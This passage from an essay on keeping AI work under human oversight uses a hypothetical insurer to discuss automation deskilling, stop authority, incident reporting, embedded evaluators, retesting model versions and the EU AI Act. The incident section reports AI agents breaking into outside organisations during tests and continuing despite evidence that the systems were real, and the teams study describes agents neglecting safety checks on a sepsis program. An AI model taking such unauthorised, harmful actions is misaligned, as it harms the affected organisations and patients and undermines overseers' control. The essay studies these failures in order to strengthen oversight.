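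A proof covers only what is in its *specification*, the precise statement of what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to write, the hard part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells this kind of verification, but their point is sound. A proof that a payment program never pays the same claim twice would still hold if the program paid the wrong customer.

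Nobody can write a precise specification for a clear and fair letter, so the insurer can't prove that the AI's drafts are good. But it could rely on them less by having an AI model write an ordinary program to calculate payments, proving that the program applies the policy's limits correctly, and leaving only the wording of the letters to the model.

### When checkers lose their skills

A person can catch 90 percent of the errors only by paying attention and knowing enough to recognise a mistake. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can undermine both. She wrote mainly about industrial control rooms, where designers often saw operators as unreliable and automated as much of their work as possible. The operators were left with the tasks the designers didn't know how to automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over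 when it failed.

Bainbridge thought this was an impossible job. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may be a beginner again when it fails. At that point something is probably wrong with the plant, so controlling it takes more skill than usual. Operators who controlled a plant by hand often arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who suddenly has to take over has no time for that. Citing earlier experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Managers sometimes made operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

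Her remedies included automatic alarms, a short period of manual control in every shift, and practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would almost never practise on the real system. In the last row of the table above, the insurer's new model makes a quarter as many mistakes, but if the checkers relax and catch only 60 percent of them, customers receive as many bad letters as before.

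Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiment of her own. Her warning that early automated plants depended on people who had once run them by hand is hard to test because the consequences would take a generation to appear. Two recent studies test parts of her argument with AI.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel with a camera to look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795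 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients on days with AI, compared with 22.4 percent on days without it. The higher rate was still no better than their rate before they started using AI. If using AI had also made the doctors in earlier trials worse at working without it, trials that compared examinations with and without AI may have overstated its benefit.

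The researchers did not assign some doctors to use AI and others never to use it, so something other than AI use may have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a specialist in medical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra work could have affected the results. Records of how long each doctor spent looking would have helped to test this, but the researchers had none. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

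Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and probably wouldn't forget what an adenoma looks like in three months. They may have looked less carefully after getting used to help. That would call for ways to keep their attention, whereas a loss of skill would call for more practice.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial of how AI affects learning a new skill, as opposed to keeping an existing one. The trial was done through a research programme at Anthropic with 52 programmers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library that helps a program do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According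 to PPC Land, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent.

The AI group was not significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. The largest gap between the groups was in finding faults in code, a skill that someone supervising an AI programmer needs. The group without AI ran into a median of three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group, and Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more by solving these errors.

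How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four people who had it write everything finished in an average of 19.5 minutes and scored 39 percent. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 percent, nearly as high as the group without AI. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 percent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may already have been more curious. The trial also lasted about an hour, and the participants had no need to use Trio again. The results can't show what happens over a career, or with newer agents that write software with less human involvement.

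In one of the pilot studies, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. If an insurer tests its staff at home on their own computers, the results may therefore reflect the AI's ability instead of theirs. The Navy found at Charleston that passing an unsupervised exam is weak evidence that someone is qualified.

The two studies support some precautions for the insurer. New staff could write their letters without AI for the first few months, and experienced staff could do the same for one letter in 20. At 20 minutes a letter, this would take the experienced staff about 170 hours a month in total. No one has shown that this is enough practice, so the insurer should compare these letters with earlier ones and increase the practice if the letters are getting worse.

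### Decide who may stop the work

On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can stop operations. The insurer can let any checker hold back a letter and give a named manager the power to stop all drafting. The manager also needs a rule for when to stop it, such as when checkers find the same serious error three times in a day. Stopping is easier if letters can wait a day or two and enough staff can write them by hand, which is another reason to keep up that skill.

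Responsibility is harder to assign when AI agents work in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers asked for one that would catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

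In the teams, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. When the task was recommending news articles, the same model's teams did only 3 points worse on safety. The gap was therefore hard to predict from a single agent's behavior or a team's results on another task.

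Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from what psychologists call *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to try the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix it when they saw it sending sick patients home. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one agent in charge of safety, with the power to change anyone's work. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told them to look for safety problems. Part of the reason may be that the agents all ran on the same model and so missed the same problems, but the experiment didn't test this separately.

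Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably work either. This seems to conflict with experience on the carrier, where everyone shares the duty to call a stop. The difference may be that a sailor often sees danger while doing an ordinary job, but an agent that has written one part of a program has to look for problems in the whole. All the agents in these experiments were versions of Claude, and the tasks set safety against cost, so teams in ordinary work may behave differently. Even a good safety lead can have the faults of the model it runs on, so the insurer would still need a person who can stop the whole team.

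### Report incidents

Rickover's formal reporting system warned crews about faults found on other ships. The insurer can record each serious error, how it got past the checks and which version of the model made it, then tell the model's developer about faults that could affect other customers.

Anthropic's response to the break-ins shows that a company can report quickly. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except one it couldn't reach, and on 30 July it published an account. But the earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the organisations it reached had noticed the intrusion, and Anthropic found the incidents only when it searched its records.

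The first search, of about 141,000 test runs, also missed an incident from January. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

Anthropic's first explanation was wrong too. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew this view. Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. When researchers re-ran the test with clearer evidence, it still kept going, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. The quick report was still useful because the affected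 organisations could start repairs before anyone had settled the cause.

People also have to take warnings seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some automatic warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and those tasks stayed in use too long. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise grown used to the high temperature beyond the relief valve. If the insurer's staff reject a warning, they should write down why, so that someone can check it later.

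### Outside inspectors

An insurer can't inspect a developer's models from the inside, but specialists may be able to do some of that for it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a trial in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning.

The arrangements have since become closer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to its employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes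 its own findings, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

American civilian reactors have had resident inspectors since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs them, assigns them to a plant and limits how long they stay so that they don't become too friendly with the staff. The plant's owner must let them in, and the commission can order the reactor to shut down. The AI companies chose their evaluators and agreed the terms with them. An evaluator's main power is to publish, and even that is limited. METR reported in November that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how fast the company's AI research was speeding up. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster.

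Embedded evaluators can still see much more than outsiders could before, and they can correct a company's account if it is misleading. But they examine the developer's models and practices, so they can't tell the insurer whether its own staff catch bad letters.

### Requalify after each new version

A sailor who joins a different submarine has to qualify again, even if the new reactor resembles the old one. The insurer should likewise retest its model whenever the version changes. It should ask the developer to give notice before changing the model and to keep the old version available while the insurer tests the new one. The tests should include letters that earlier versions got wrong and new ones, because the developer may have fixed the known examples without fixing the underlying fault.

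A small sample of fresh letters can miss a real increase in mistakes. If the old version made serious mistakes in 2 percent of letters, the insurer would expect about 20 in a sample of 1,000, but chance could easily produce anywhere from 11 to 29. If it rejected any new version that made 30 or more, it would miss a rise to 3 percent nearly half the time. With 4,000 letters and a limit of 98 mistakes, it would catch that rise about 98 percent of the time. The insurer could reach 4,000 letters by having people check the new version's letters thoroughly for a couple of weeks before relaxing to the normal routine.

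Anthropic's experience supports testing in both directions. In its simulated version of the break-in, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for Mythos 5. The newer models were safer in this exercise, but still not safe enough to use without other barriers. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the exercise was a simulation, so they may behave differently on real systems. Anthropic's tests before releasing Mythos 5 had not revealed the problem.

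The people who check the letters may also need to requalify. A new version may stop inventing clause numbers but start leaving out deadlines, and a checker still looking for the old mistake could miss the new one.

### What EU law will require

The European Union's AI Act will make some of these steps compulsory for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that choose job applicants, judge people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The insurer's letters about property claims probably fall outside this category.

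The Act divides the work between *providers*, who develop a system, and *deployers*, the organisations that use it. Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remember that they may tend to rely on its output too much, which the Act calls *automation bias*;
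- interpret the output correctly, and ignore or reverse it if necessary;
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

Article 26 requires deployers to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

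Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for purposes the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

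The Act requires effective oversight but doesn't specify what share of errors an overseer has to catch. A company could appoint a trained person with a stop button and still let 80 bad decisions through each month, so planting errors would be a useful way to test whether the oversight works. The Act is more specific about systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. If both people see only the same blurred photograph, they may well make the same mistake.
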